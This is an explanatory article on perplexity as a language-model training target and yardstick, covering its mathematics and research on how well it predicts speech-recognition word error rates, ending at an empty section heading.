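# Perplexity as a training target and yardstick for language models: where it stops tracking capability and safety

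## What does perplexity measure, and why are language models trained on it?

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. A language model is a program that gives a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word, given the words before it. Its perplexity on a text is low if it gave high probabilities to the words that came next. Researchers at IBM introduced the measure in 1977 for work on speech recognition, where lower perplexity usually, though not always, went with fewer transcription errors. The large language models behind today's chatbots and coding agents are first trained to minimise the same quantity. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a basis for shared limits on AI development.

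### From probabilities to perplexity

The unit that a model predicts is a token. Early systems took whole words as tokens. Today's models mostly use fragments of words, so that any rare name or typing error is some sequence of known pieces. At each position in a text the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and these probabilities add up to one. The probability of the whole text then follows from the chain rule of probability (the upright bar means "given"):

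P(x₁ x₂ x₃ …) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁ x₂) × …

The chain rule is exact and assumes nothing about language, but a model's method of estimating the factors does. An n-gram model, the standard kind for decades, estimates each word's probability by counting, using only the previous n−1 words as context. In a bigram model (n = 2), the probability of "Chinese" after "want" is the number of times "want Chinese" occurs in the training text, divided by the number of times "want" occurs. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, calculate such probabilities from 9,332 queries to a restaurant guide for Berkeley, California. After "want", "Chinese" has a probability of 0.0065 and "English" 0.0011. These estimates come only from counting words, but they also reflect what people in Berkeley wanted to eat.

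The probability of a text shrinks with every further token, so a useful score has to average over the length. For a text of N tokens, the loss is the average negative log probability per token, and perplexity is its exponential:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

perplexity = exp(loss)

The loss is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Its unit is the nat with natural logarithms and the bit with base-2 logarithms. In bits, perplexity is 2 to the power of the loss, which gives the same value as the calculation in nats. Equivalently, perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the actual tokens.

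If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their negative base-2 logarithms are 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits, an average of 2 bits per token. The perplexity is 2² = 4. A model choosing at random among four equally likely tokens at every step would have the same perplexity, which is why people often describe perplexity as the effective number of options. A single very low probability can raise perplexity sharply. If the third token had received 1/1024 instead of 1/8, the average loss would be 3.75 bits per token and the perplexity about 13.5. If any token had received a probability of zero, the perplexity would be infinite.

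Jurafsky and Martin trained three n-gram models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. The model that ignored context had a perplexity of 962, the model that used one word of context had 170, and the model that used two had 109. These perplexities correspond to 9.9, 7.4 and 6.8 bits per word, so the first word of context reduced the bits needed far more than the second.

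### Why the loss has a floor

Suppose that the text comes from some true distribution P, while the model's distribution is Q. Over a long text the loss approaches the cross-entropy

H(P, Q) = −Σ P(x) log Q(x)

Adding and subtracting Σ P(x) log P(x) splits this into two parts:

H(P, Q) = −Σ P(x) log P(x) + Σ P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x)) = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

The first part, H(P), is the entropy of the text, which is the uncertainty that would remain for a reader who knew all the true probabilities. The second, D(P‖Q), is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the model from the truth, which is the extra loss from the model's wrong probabilities. It cannot be negative. Because the logarithm is concave, the average of log(Q/P) under P, which equals −D(P‖Q), is at most the logarithm of the average of Q/P. That second average is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most 0. The divergence is zero only if Q equals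 P.

Jurafsky and Martin use an example from a standard information theory textbook that illustrates the split between entropy and divergence. Bets fall on eight horses with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for each of the last four, 1/64. The entropy is 2 bits. A model that assigns all eight horses equal probability has a loss of 3 bits, of which 1 bit is divergence. Its perplexity is 8, compared with 4 for a perfect model. Further training cannot bring perplexity below 4, because that much uncertainty about the next bet is unavoidable.

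Training a language model can reduce the divergence part of its loss but not the entropy, which is a property of the text. Since nobody knows the true distribution of English, nobody can tell how much of a loss of, say, 2 bits a better model could remove. The entropy is also a lower bound on the loss only on average, over text that is new to the model. A model whose training data included the test passage can score far below it, which is why evaluators use held-out text. A smaller problem is that the statistics of natural language change over time, while the theorem that lets one long sample stand for the whole distribution assumes they do not.

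Claude Shannon made an early attempt to find the floor for English in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), using a person as the predictor. The subject guessed a passage letter by letter, with the space as a 27th letter, and kept guessing until each letter was right. In one passage of 102 symbols, the first guess was right 79 times. Shannon recorded how many guesses each letter took and argued that these numbers hold the same information as the passage, since an exact copy of the subject could rebuild the passage from them. The statistics of the guess numbers therefore put bounds on the entropy of the text. With 100 preceding letters known, the bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, compared with 4.76 bits if all 27 symbols were equally likely. As a perplexity, that is a choice among roughly 1.5 to 2.5 letters. The samples were small and came from one book, a biography of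 Thomas Jefferson, and Shannon warned of considerable sampling error.

Every model's loss is an upper bound on the entropy of the text, so the loss falls toward the entropy as models improve. *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English* (Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, 1992) reported 1.75 bits per character from a word trigram model. According to The Gradient's *Evaluation Metrics for Language Modeling*, W. J. Teahan and John Cleary used a file-compression program four years later to reach 1.46 bits per character on the last chapter of the Jefferson biography Shannon had used.

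### Compression and maximum likelihood

That a file compressor can serve as a language model is no accident. The best possible code spends −log₂ q bits on a symbol of probability q, so likely symbols get short codes. In the horse example the favourite gets the code 0, the next horse 10, then 110 and 1110, and the four outsiders get six digits each. A day's bets then cost 2 bits apiece on average, where plain numbering would cost 3. A model with a loss of 2 bits per token can likewise squeeze a text into about 2 bits per token, provided that the receiver has the same model to decode it. A text of 1,000 characters at 1.2 bits per character shrinks from 1,000 bytes to 150. The loss is thus a length, and the divergence is the part of the length that a better model would save. (The size of the model itself does not enter into the count.)

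Minimising the loss is also maximum likelihood estimation, a standard way to fit a statistical model by choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the training text, divided by a fixed N. Because the logarithm increases with its argument, the parameters with the lowest loss are those that give the text its highest probability. For an n-gram model, the solution can be calculated directly from counts. If a word occurs 400 times in a million, the maximum likelihood estimate of its probability is 0.0004. A neural network has no such formula, so training lowers the loss through many small adjustments to the parameters.

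Predicting text is an attractive training target for several reasons. The text itself supplies the correct answer for every token, so nobody has to label it. The loss changes smoothly with the model's parameters, so training can improve them through small adjustments. Expected loss is lowest only when the predicted distribution matches the true one, so assigning probabilities that are too high or too low cannot reduce it. These advantages don't concern what the model will be used for. Training on prediction also depends on the empirical hope that whatever helps to predict text, such as grammar, facts and local tastes in restaurants, will help with other tasks.

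### When two perplexities are comparable

Perplexity depends on both the model and the text, so a figure given alone means little. To compare two models, the test text must be the same for both, and so must its normalisation, the cleanup done before the test. Lower-casing everything makes a text easier to predict, and so does replacing rare words. In WikiText, a widely used test set made from Wikipedia articles, a single placeholder replaces every word that occurred fewer than three times, and a model gets full credit for predicting the placeholder without having to identify the original word. The Gradient also recommends reporting how much preceding text a model could use, since longer context generally lowers the loss.

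Perplexity also depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Two models might give a 12-byte passage the same probability, for a total loss of 24 bits, but one splits it into four tokens and the other into eight. The first then has a loss of 6 bits per token and a perplexity of 64, while the second has a loss of 3 bits per token and a perplexity of 8, even though both predict the passage equally well. This is why Jurafsky and Martin say that perplexities can be compared only between models with identical vocabularies.

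The remedy is to divide the total by something that does not depend on how the model cuts the text. For a text of B bytes,

bits per byte = −(1/B) × Σ log₂ P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) = (loss in bits) × N / B

Both models in the example come out at 2 bits per byte. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) recommends this measure for comparing models that split text into different tokens. An older conversion that The Gradient describes shows how much the choice of unit can distort perplexity. In a text whose words average 5.6 characters, a model that needs one bit per character has a perplexity of 2 per character and about 49 per word. Bits per byte corrects only for the difference in tokens. If one laboratory lower-cased its test text, or if the text had leaked into the training data, the comparison is still invalid.

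### Perplexity in speech recognition

Perplexity was first used to measure the difficulty of speech recognition tasks. In the 1970s, laboratories tested their recognisers on different artificial tasks with restricted grammars and needed a way to compare them. Jelinek, Mercer, Bahl and Baker (1977) showed by counterexample that vocabulary size and branching factor are poor measures of difficulty. Branching factor is the average number of words the grammar allows at each point, and it counts improbable words the same as likely ones. The CMU-AIX05 task had 1,011 words and a branching factor of 35, while IBM's Raleigh task had 250 words and a branching factor of about 7. But perplexity per word was 6.4 for CMU-AIX05 and 7.7 for Raleigh, so the task with four times the vocabulary offered slightly less choice once word probabilities were taken into account. They preferred perplexity, though they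 acknowledged that "it too has certain weaknesses".

The decomposition above explains how perplexity, first used to measure the difficulty of texts, later became a measure of models. If a good model has higher perplexity on one text than on another, that suggests the first text is harder to predict. When two models are compared on the same text, the entropy is the same for both, so any difference in their loss is a difference in divergence.

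IBM wanted such models for recognisers that combined two kinds of evidence. Given a recording A, Jelinek writes, the task is to find the word sequence W that maximises P(A|W) × P(W). An acoustic model supplies the first factor, the probability that these words would produce this sound. The language model supplies the second, the probability that someone would say these words. The product comes from Bayes' rule, which also divides by P(A), but P(A) is the same for every candidate and so does not affect the choice. "I will be back soonish" and "I will be bassoon dish" sound much alike, but the second factor favours the first sentence. *Automatic Speech Recognition* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes several newer recognisers that still add a language model's log probability to their own score, with a weight that engineers tune on speech set aside for the purpose.

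The standard measure of the result is the word error rate. A program lines up the recogniser's transcript with a correct one and finds the smallest number of changes that turns one into the other:

word error rate = 100 × (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / (words spoken)

In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a speech recognizer transcribed 13 words of a telephone conversation with six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion, a word error rate of 76.9%. The rate can exceed 100% because insertions count as errors. All words count equally, so omitting "of" adds as much to the rate as omitting "Tuesday". The rate depends only on the words in the final transcript, not on the probabilities that led to them, and those words depend on the acoustic model as well as the language model.

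### Training target and yardstick

A modern language model goes through two phases of training, and perplexity is the target throughout the first but only in the opening part of the second. The first phase, pretraining, starts with a neural network with random parameters and a filtered collection of web pages, books and code that often runs to trillions of tokens. At each position, the network computes probabilities for the next token, and the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The next prediction then starts from the real text, even if the network gave a different token the highest probability. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

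Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. It commonly begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model still learns to predict text, but from a much smaller set of example answers to instructions. Reinforcement learning follows. The model writes whole answers of its own, and training makes those with high rewards more probable. The reward may come from a second model trained on people's preferences, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program compiles or a mathematical result is correct. Since the aim is no longer to match a given text, developers use a different measure. Van Duijn and colleagues list perplexity as the standard metric for pretraining and the share of tasks solved as the standard metric for post-training.

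Even in pretraining, perplexity has two roles. As a target, it is the loss on the training text, which a model can lower by memorising. The works of Shakespeare run to 884,647 words, but only six different tokens follow "It cannot be" in them, so a 4-gram model trained on them will reproduce a line of *King John*, but it is close to useless on the *Wall Street Journal*. As a yardstick, perplexity is measured on held-out text, and one can apply it to any model that outputs probabilities, whatever the model was trained to do. This measure becomes less reliable with use, because a team that tests every small change on the same text ends up fitting its model to that text. It is therefore good practice to keep one held-out set for daily work and another for a single test at the end.

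Jurafsky and Martin treat perplexity as a quick substitute for testing a language model in its application. The formula doesn't measure performance there, but they consider it useful because lower perplexity usually goes with better performance. They advise confirming any gain on the real task wherever possible. For a speech recogniser, that means running it once with each language model and comparing the word error rates.

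## How well did perplexity predict speech recognition errors?

Chin-Hui Lee and his student I-Fan Chen made such a comparison on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, changing only the recogniser's language model. *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise*, a 2013 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, reports their results. With a trigram model, perplexity was 58 and the word error rate was 5.1%. With a bigram model, perplexity was 110 and the error rate was 7.4%. With a unigram model, which uses only how common each word is, perplexity was 742 and the error rate was 32.8%. Without any language model, so that all of the roughly 5,000 words in the vocabulary were equally likely at every position, perplexity was 4,987 and the error rate was 69.2%.

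Perplexity ranked the four set-ups correctly, but they differed so much that almost any sensible measure would have too. Researchers were usually choosing between much more similar models, and they wanted to choose without running a recogniser.

### Why researchers wanted a substitute for the error rate

Measuring the word error rate required a complete recogniser and often hours of computing. The result also depended on the laboratory's acoustic model and search program, so researchers could not tell from two laboratories' error rates which had the better language model. Even within one laboratory, a fair test required retuning the recogniser for each new language model. Vincent Vanhoucke, a speech researcher who commented on the Language Log post, said the language model's log probability was typically given a weight of 12 to 16. With a multiplier that large, a badly chosen weight could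 hide an improvement in the language model.

Perplexity can be calculated from just a text and a model. In *Analyzing and Improving Statistical Language Models for Speech Recognition*, Ueberla (1994) wrote that this appealed to researchers because it let them "divide and conquer", with one group improving the language model and another the acoustic model, each using its own measure. He knew of published cases in which the model with the higher perplexity gave better recognition, but perplexity was still the only widely accepted measure.

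Developers also used perplexity to tune some models' internal settings automatically. A mixture model, for example, takes a weighted average of several smaller models' probabilities, with the weights chosen to minimise perplexity on held-out text. Ito, Kohda and Ostendorf (1999) pointed out in *A New Metric for Stochastic Language Model Evaluation* that this tuning would take thousands of recognition experiments without a measure based on text alone.

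### Thirty-five models on Broadcast News

Chen, Beeferman and Rosenfeld (1998), in *Evaluation Metrics for Language Models*, compared perplexity with word error rate. They built 35 language models for Broadcast News, a collection of American radio and television news, and measured each one's word error rate by rescoring lattices. A lattice is a graph of candidate transcripts that a recogniser produces in one pass over a recording, with an acoustic score attached to each candidate word. Researchers can then use a new language model to find the best path through the graph without repeating the acoustic work, but the resulting transcript can't include a word that is missing from the lattice.

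Perplexity predicted word error rate very well for n-gram models trained on text from the same domain. The correlation between log perplexity and word error rate was 0.99, where 1 would mean that all the points lay exactly on a rising straight line.

The agreement weakened once the comparison included other kinds of models. For the mixed set, the linear correlation was 0.92 and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.80. A third measure, the share of all model pairs that perplexity ordered correctly minus the share it ordered wrongly, was 0.69. Ignoring ties, this means that perplexity ordered about 85% of the pairs correctly.

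Perplexity predicted errors less well on all three measures for nine Switchboard models, with values of 0.85, 0.73 and 0.56. Switchboard is a collection of recorded telephone conversations. The value of 0.56 means that perplexity put 28 of the 36 possible pairs of models in the right order and eight in the wrong order. A developer who used it to choose between two of these models would have picked the worse one more than a fifth of the time. With only nine models, a few reversals between models of nearly equal quality can change the value a lot, but developers mostly used perplexity to choose between such models.

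### Why a straight line is plausible

Chen and colleagues also had an argument for why log perplexity and word error rate should be related at all. Both are averages over the words of the test. Suppose that the chance of misrecognising a word falls in a straight line as the log of its probability pᵢ under the language model rises:

chance of error on word i = α − β × log pᵢ

Averaging over all N words gives

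word error rate = α − β × (1/N) × Σ log pᵢ = α + β × log(perplexity)

The average of the negative log probabilities is just the loss, so the error rate is a straight-line function of log perplexity. (This leaves aside words that the recogniser inserts where nobody spoke.)

The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that the chance of an error depends only on the probability of the spoken word, with the same α and β for every model in the comparison. This is more plausible for a family of similar n-gram models than for a mixed collection, which is consistent with the drop from 0.99 to 0.92. The second is that the relation is a straight line, which fails at the extremes because the chance of an error must stay between 0 and 1. For example, if a recogniser already gets a word right every time, raising the word's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers perplexity but removes no errors.

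One replacement that Chen and colleagues tried uses a curve learned from actual recognition results instead of the assumed line. Another imitates the whole error calculation without recordings or an acoustic model. For a given test text, a program generates artificial lattices containing the correct words and made-up competitors. The language model picks a path through each lattice, and the program counts the errors as it would with a real one. Unlike perplexity, the resulting error rate takes the competing words into account.

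Both approaches predicted the error rates of the mixed set better than perplexity did. For the in-domain n-gram models, perplexity was already at 0.99, which left little room for improvement. Chen and colleagues still concluded that no measure, old or new, was accurate enough to evaluate language models effectively for speech recognition. Ito and colleagues read this as advice to rely on the word error rate alone and disagreed, because automatic tuning would then require thousands of experiments. The disagreement is partly about what the measure is for. A measure that misorders 15% of pairs could still be useful for setting the shares in a mixture, but it's a poor basis for concluding that one model is better than another.

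### Adding text from other sources

Transcribed conversation is expensive, so developers often added cheaper text from other sources, such as newspapers or news broadcasts. Iyer, Ostendorf and Meteer (1997), in *Analyzing and Predicting Language Model Improvements*, studied models built this way. They found that the share of three-word sequences in the test that also occur in the training text predicted recognition errors better than perplexity did. This measure is cruder than perplexity because it ignores the probability the model assigns to each sequence.

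Like perplexity, the share of known trigrams can at best be used to compare models on one task with one recogniser. Ciprian Chelba, another speech researcher who commented on the Language Log post, described a voice search system with an n-gram model built from 250 billion words. Its training data contained 97% of the trigrams in the test, but the word error rate was still between 15% and 17%.

Ito and colleagues ran a similar experiment. They trained one trigram model on 2.3 million words of Switchboard conversation and another on 36 million words of CNN news. They then combined the two in eleven mixtures, raising the conversational model's share from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. A recogniser had already produced its 100 best guesses for each test sentence, and each mixture chose among them. They reported a correlation of 0.59 between perplexity and word accuracy, which is poor.

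The mixtures performed very similarly, though. The best one gave the conversational model a share of only 0.2 and got 55.8% of words right. With a different setting of the language model's weight, the best one gave it a share of 0.5 and got 55.7%. The test had 7,744 words, so if errors were independent, chance alone would move each accuracy figure by about 0.6 points. Testing every mixture on the same sentences cancels some of this noise, but the differences are so small that no measure could be expected to reproduce the ranking exactly.

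In another experiment, Ito and colleagues built 47 models for dialogues about sightseeing in Kyoto and simulated the recogniser by corrupting 13% of the speech sounds. The correlation between perplexity and accuracy was only −0.36, where −1 would have been perfect. It may have been weak partly because the models had different vocabularies. Each replaced its rare words with a placeholder, as in WikiText, but the cutoff for "rare" varied from model to model, so their perplexities were not strictly comparable.

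### The power law

Klakow and Peters (2002), in *Testing the correlation of word error rate and perplexity*, defended perplexity, with a different curve. They gave theoretical arguments for a close relation between the two quantities and then tested whether measurements fit a power law:

log(WER) = a × log(PPL) + b

Here WER is the word error rate and PPL is the perplexity. Taking exponentials of both sides gives WER = e^b × PPL^a. Multiplying perplexity by a factor r therefore multiplies the error rate by about r^a, so the slope a measures how sensitive errors are to relative changes in perplexity, as *Revisiting the Relation Between Language Model Perplexity and ASR Word Error Rate* (Zeineldeen, Zeyer and colleagues, 2026) explains. The offset b depends on the rest of the recogniser and on the task.

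Under a power law, halving perplexity always removes the same percentage of the errors. With a slope of 0.5, for example, it would cut errors by 29%, whether the error rate started at 40% or at 4%. Under Chen and colleagues' straight line, halving perplexity instead always lowers the error rate by the same number of percentage points.

Klakow and Peters measured perplexity and error rate on limited samples of text and speech, so some scatter around the true curve was unavoidable. They tested whether the data departed from a power law by more than this uncertainty allowed, and found no evidence to reject the power law. This doesn't show that the power law is correct, because other curves may pass the same test when the models cover a narrow range.

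The *Wall Street Journal* results at the start of this section show how much the curves differ over a wide range. A power law through the trigram and bigram results has a slope of 0.58. It predicts an error rate of 22% for the unigram model and 68% with no language model. The measured rates were 32.8% and 69.2%. A straight line through the same two points predicts 14% and 21%. The power law is far closer with no language model, but its prediction for the unigram model is still more than ten percentage points too low. A third curve fits reasonably well. Language Log noted that the four points lie near a straight line if one plots the log odds of an error, log(WER / (1 − WER)), against the loss in bits. Four points from one recogniser are too few to show which curve is right.

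In *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, Goodman (2001) favoured a linear relationship between recognition errors and loss, the logarithm of perplexity, and supported it with a thought experiment. If the training text includes x% of the test text and the model has a context of a thousand words, it will predict that part of the test almost perfectly, so its loss will fall by about x%. If the search makes no mistakes, the recogniser will transcribe the same part perfectly, so errors will fall by x% too. Goodman admitted that there was little evidence for the claim. In his own experiments, errors correlated equally well with perplexity and with its logarithm, because the models covered too narrow a range to distinguish the two.

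If errors fall in proportion to the loss, small gains in perplexity remove very few errors. Even halving perplexity from 128 to 64 would remove only 14% of them, because it lowers the loss from 7 bits to 6. In Lee's recogniser, going from the bigram to the trigram model lowered the loss by 13% but the errors by 31%. Real improvements are usually unlike Goodman's thought experiment, in which all of the gain falls on a few passages that the model has memorised.

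The connection that has been proved mathematically so far is looser than any of these curves. In *Classification Error Bound for Low Bayes Error Conditions in Machine Learning*, Yang, Eminyan and colleagues (2025) assumed a perfect acoustic model and a task on which the best possible recogniser makes few errors. Under these conditions, they proved that the error rate counted position by position, which approximates the word error rate, cannot exceed a linear function of log perplexity. Lowering perplexity lowers this limit, but the actual error rate can be anywhere below it, so a model with lower perplexity may still make more errors. Yang and colleagues note that a theoretical account of the power law would need tighter upper and lower limits.

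### Each recogniser and task has its own curve

The curve for one recogniser does not hold for another recogniser or for other speech. According to *Quantifying the Role of Textual Predictability in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Robertson, Penn and Dunbar, 2024), Klakow and Peters themselves remarked that the slope falls and the constant grows as acoustic conditions become harder.

Robertson and colleagues' own data show the same pattern. They sorted utterances into three groups by how well a neural language model predicted the words, using the same boundaries for every collection of speech. On clean recordings of people reading aloud, one of their recognisers had an error rate of 2.4% on the most predictable group and 5.9% on the least predictable, about two and a half times as high. On interviews with African American speakers from Princeville, North Carolina, the rates were 52.4% and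 68.6%. This gap is much larger in percentage points, but the higher rate is only 1.3 times the lower one. Better prediction of the text removes a smaller fraction of the errors when the recogniser gets half the words wrong anyway.

Perplexity is even less reliable for comparing different tasks. ISIP's *Performance vs. Perplexity*, a course page from a speech research group, lists typical results from the period. Air travel queries, with a perplexity of 12, had the same 4% error rate as a 1,000-word database task with a perplexity of 60. Telephone conversation had a lower perplexity than the *Wall Street Journal* (100 to 150, compared with 200 to 250) but twice the error rate (30%, compared with 15%). Error rates often depend more on whether the likely words sound alike than on how many likely words there are.

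The same page gives a formula from William Fisher of the US standards institute NIST, dated May 2000:

word error rate (%) ≈ −12.37 + 6.48 × log₂(perplexity)

At a perplexity of 125, the formula gives an error rate of 33%, close to the figure for telephone conversation. At 225, it gives 38%, more than double the listed rate for the *Wall Street Journal*. A fitted line like this may be useful for one kind of speech, but its coefficients don't apply to all speech.

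They describe human listeners even less well. Language Log extended the trend from Lee's experiment to a vocabulary of 26,000 equally likely words, which predicted an error rate of 90.5%. In a 1978 experiment by George Doddington and Barbara Hydrick, listeners had an error rate of 2.3% on isolated words from a vocabulary of that size. The comparison is rough because isolated words are easier to recognize than continuous speech, and Language Log warned against trusting the extrapolation.

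### How a strong correlation can hide wrong rankings

The size of a correlation depends on which models are in the comparison as well as on how well perplexity predicts their errors. Suppose that error rates scatter around the fitted line with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points. The correlation r then follows from

r² = 1 − (scatter around the line / spread of all the error rates)²

If perplexity predicts error rates with a scatter of 1.2 points, the correlation depends on how much the models' error rates vary. It is 0.99 when their standard deviation is 10 points, but only 0.60 when it is 1.5 points. Adding a few very bad models to a test can therefore make perplexity look like an excellent guide without making its predictions any more accurate. Even with a correlation of 0.99, a scatter of 1.2 points is too large to tell which of two models is better when their true difference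 is half a point.

Clarkson and Robinson (1999), in *Towards Improved Language Model Evaluation Measures*, tested 50 models for Broadcast News, more than Chen and colleagues had. These included bigrams, trigrams, mixtures and models that raise the probability of recently used words. Training them on different amounts of text from two collections gave a wide range of quality. Clarkson and Robinson computed perplexity on the transcripts of the same six programmes that the recogniser had to transcribe, so a mismatch between the two tests could not weaken the result.

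The correlation with word error rate was 0.955 for perplexity and 0.966 for its logarithm. Taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the models, so both measures had a rank correlation of 0.955 and a pairwise correlation of 0.840. Ignoring ties, perplexity put about 8% of the 1,225 possible pairs of the fifty models, or nearly a hundred, in the wrong order.

Clarkson and Robinson also built two models with the same perplexity, 134.4. One was a trigram model. The other was a mixture model, which would have had a lower perplexity if trained on the same text, so they trained it on only 42% of that text. The recogniser's error rate was 37.9% with the trigram model and 39.3% with the mixture. Perplexity depends only on the probabilities a model gives to the words people said, and Clarkson and Robinson suspected that the two models differed in the probabilities they gave to the wrong words.

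## Why did lower perplexity sometimes leave the task no better done?

To follow up their suspicion, Clarkson and Robinson sorted the words of the test text into 100 bins by the log probability each model gave them, then plotted the share of words in each bin. The two models' curves were almost identical, so no average or count of these probabilities could explain why one model caused more errors. Clarkson and Robinson concluded that the explanation lay in the probabilities of words that nobody had said. It could also lie in which words each model predicted well, because the plot doesn't show this and a recogniser needs more help with some words than with others.

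### A wrong word can outscore the right one

A recogniser makes an error when a wrong candidate, which perplexity ignores, gets a higher total score than the right one. In a lecture on speech recognition, Picheny, Ramabhadran and colleagues (2016), in *Language Modeling/Pronunciation Modeling*, use "hour" and "our" as an example of words that only the language model can tell apart. Suppose that someone says "hour", that both words get the same acoustic score, and that the rest of the sentence favours neither. Two language models might then give these results:

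| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "hour" | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Probability of "our" | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Loss on the spoken word | 3.3 bits | 4.3 bits |
| Perplexity on the spoken word | 10 | 20 |
| Word in the transcript | "our" (wrong) | "hour" (right) |

Model A has half Model B's perplexity on this word but gets it wrong. A developer could turn B into A by adding training text in which both words are more common. The extra probability would come from words that sound nothing like "hour" and were never likely to replace it. The transcript would get worse even though perplexity improved.

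### The sound already settles many words

Perplexity also counts every word equally, including those that a recogniser would get right from the sound alone. In a ten-word sentence containing "Massachusetts", a new language model might raise the probability of that word from 0.01 to 0.16, which lowers the loss on it by 4 bits. It might also halve the probabilities of three short, easily confused words, which raises the loss on each by 1 bit. Over the whole sentence, the average loss falls by 0.1 bits per word and perplexity falls by 7%. But the language model was hardly needed to recognise "Massachusetts", and the recogniser is now more likely to miss the three short words.

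Spoken letters, by contrast, are much harder to tell apart by sound, because letters such as "b", "d" and "e" are short and differ by a single brief sound. In the typical results that ISIP lists, a task of spoken letters and digits has a perplexity of only 36 but an error rate of 8%, twice that of the 1,000-word database task, which has a perplexity of 60.

A result from Google's voice search is consistent with this explanation. In *Query Language Modeling for Voice Search*, Chelba, Schalkwyk and colleagues shrank an n-gram model by pruning it, which means removing word sequences that contribute little. Perplexity rose by half, but the word error rate rose by only about a tenth. We would expect this if most of the lost predictive power concerned words that were easy to hear, although the two figures alone can't establish that.

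### The exact probabilities matter less than the order

If two candidates sound the same, the recogniser's choice depends only on which is more probable, but perplexity depends on the exact probabilities. Suppose a model gives three words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Squaring these and rescaling them to sum to one gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The order of the words stays the same, but if the speaker said the third word, the perplexity on it rises from 10 to 46.

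Recognisers distort the probabilities in much the same way. Multiplying a log probability by a weight of 12 is the same as raising the probability to the 12th power, and the recogniser doesn't rescale the results afterwards. The size of a word's lead still matters somewhat, because the language model may have to outweigh acoustic evidence for the wrong word, but increasing the lead beyond what that requires changes nothing.

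Clarkson and Robinson tested whether a word's rank would predict errors better than its probability. At each position, they ranked the whole vocabulary from most to least probable and noted the rank of the word that was said. Across their 50 models, the average logarithm of this rank had a correlation of 0.967 with recognition performance, compared with 0.966 for the average log probability. The two measures performed alike because they hold nearly the same information. Within a single model, a word's probability and its rank had a correlation of −0.985. For these models, using exact probabilities did little harm by itself. Rank in the full vocabulary also doesn't show whether the words ranked above the correct one sound similar to it.

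They also tested an older idea from IBM, that errors mostly happen where the language model gives the spoken word a very low probability. The number of words with a probability below 2⁻¹⁵ (about 1 in 33,000) had a correlation of only 0.833 with the error rate. Higher cutoffs gave stronger correlations, but none as strong as perplexity's.

### Measures that take in the other words

The measure that Clarkson and Robinson finally recommended adds the entropy of the model's own prediction. At position i this is

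Hᵢ = −Σ P(w | history) log₂ P(w | history)

where the sum runs over every word w in the vocabulary. It is low if the model concentrates its probability on a few words and high if it spreads the probability widely, whichever word comes next. On its own, average entropy predicted errors poorly, with a correlation of 0.799. But it was only loosely related to the probability of the spoken word, so it could add information. The combined measure is

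C(λ) = (1/n) × Σ [(1 − λ) × log₂ P(wᵢ | history) − λ × Hᵢ]

With λ = 0, this is the loss with its sign reversed. The best value they tried was λ = 0.1, which raised the linear correlation from 0.966 to 0.971 and the pairwise correlation from 0.840 to 0.868. Ignoring ties, the number of wrongly ordered pairs fell from 98 to about 81 out of 1,225. They picked 0.1 using the same 50 models, so part of the gain may be luck.

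The entropy term rewards concentrated predictions, even though too much probability on one wrong word caused the error in the "hour" example. Concentration may still help because it usually leaves fewer words with enough probability to compete. This would also fit the two models with equal perplexity, since the mixture led to more errors and averaging several distributions tends to flatten them.

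The practical reason for the work was a problem with mixtures. In an earlier study, Clarkson and Robinson had built mixtures with much lower perplexity than an ordinary trigram model, but the error rate did not improve, even when they chose the weights to maximise the probability of the correct transcript of the test speech. They now chose the weights of 30-part mixtures to maximise C(0.1) instead. With components trained on broadcast news, the error rate fell from 38.2% to 38.1% when they set the weights using the recogniser's first attempt at a transcript, and from 38.0% to 37.9% when they used the correct transcript. With components trained on the British National Corpus, a general collection of British English, it fell from 42.3% to 41.9% and from 41.8% to 41.6%. The overall difference was statistically significant at the 1% level, but small compared with the 1.4-point gap between the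 two models with equal perplexity.

Ito and colleagues compared the spoken word directly with its strongest competitor:

dᵢ = log P(wᵢ | history) − log P(best other word | history)

G = (1/n) × Σ f(dᵢ / σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the log probabilities of the spoken words. The function f leaves values between two thresholds unchanged and cuts off those outside them. A word already far ahead of its competitors will be recognised anyway, and one far behind will be lost anyway, so further changes in either direction shouldn't count.

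For the 47 Kyoto models, this measure had a correlation of 0.82 with word accuracy, compared with only −0.36 for perplexity. For the eleven mixtures of conversation and news, the correlations were 0.81 for the new measure and 0.59 for perplexity. With the other setting of the language model's weight, the new measure's correlation was 0.93.

These correlations are less impressive than they look, because Ito and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the highest correlation on the same models they were testing. With two adjustable thresholds, it is easy to fit eleven models of nearly equal accuracy. The best thresholds were 0.8 and −2.8 in the first experiment but 3.1 and −0.1 in the second. Ito and colleagues expected the right values to depend on the acoustic model, the language model's weight and how many candidates the search keeps, but had no way to set them in advance. They also acknowledged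 that the measure was hard to calculate for models other than n-gram models.

The strongest competing word may also sound nothing like the right one. In the "hour" example, Model B might give "day" a probability of 0.30. The measure would then put "hour" 2.6 bits behind "day" in Model B, but only 1 bit behind "our" in Model A if "our" was that model's strongest competitor. Model B would look worse, although no recogniser would mistake "hour" for "day".

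### Adding the sound to the measure

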